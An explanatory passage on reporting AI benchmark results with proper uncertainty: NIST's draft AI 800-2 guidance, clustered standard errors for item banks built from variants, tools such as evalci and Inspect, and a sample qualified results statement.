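NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. Under the draft, evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralizing, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) discusses practice 3.3, "Report Qualified Claims". A final version of the guide doesn't seem to have appeared, and the International Network's guidance from July still links to the draft. That guidance recommends a power analysis and a varied set of items, but doesn't cover how to interpret results.

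Miller suggests printing the number of questions and the number of groups next to each standard error. This would help readers a lot with banks made of variants. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's data, the standard error that accounts for this grouping was three times the usual one.

Free software can do most of these calculations. The evalci library by Chandrahas takes a table with one row for each model's answer to each item and calculates Wilson intervals, paired tests, corrections for multiple comparisons and intervals based on resampling whole groups. Its standard planning formula treats the two models' answers as unrelated and gives nearly 390 items as the number needed to detect a difference between scores of 50% and 60%. A simulation option can account for the same items being hard for both models. Inspect, a widely used program for running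 tests, has a built-in function for the usual standard error, which is too small when the items are variants of a few seed tasks.

Software can't determine whether the tasks fairly represent a wider set, so the author has to describe how they were chosen. A complete report of the comparison in the study plan could read: "Model A scored 10 points higher than model B on 140 relation-tracking tasks, each with five wordings (standard error 3.6 points, calculated from the 140 task averages). Two authors wrote the tasks from the published description and froze them as version 1.0 before testing. Reviewers checked 400 answers and found nine scoring errors."
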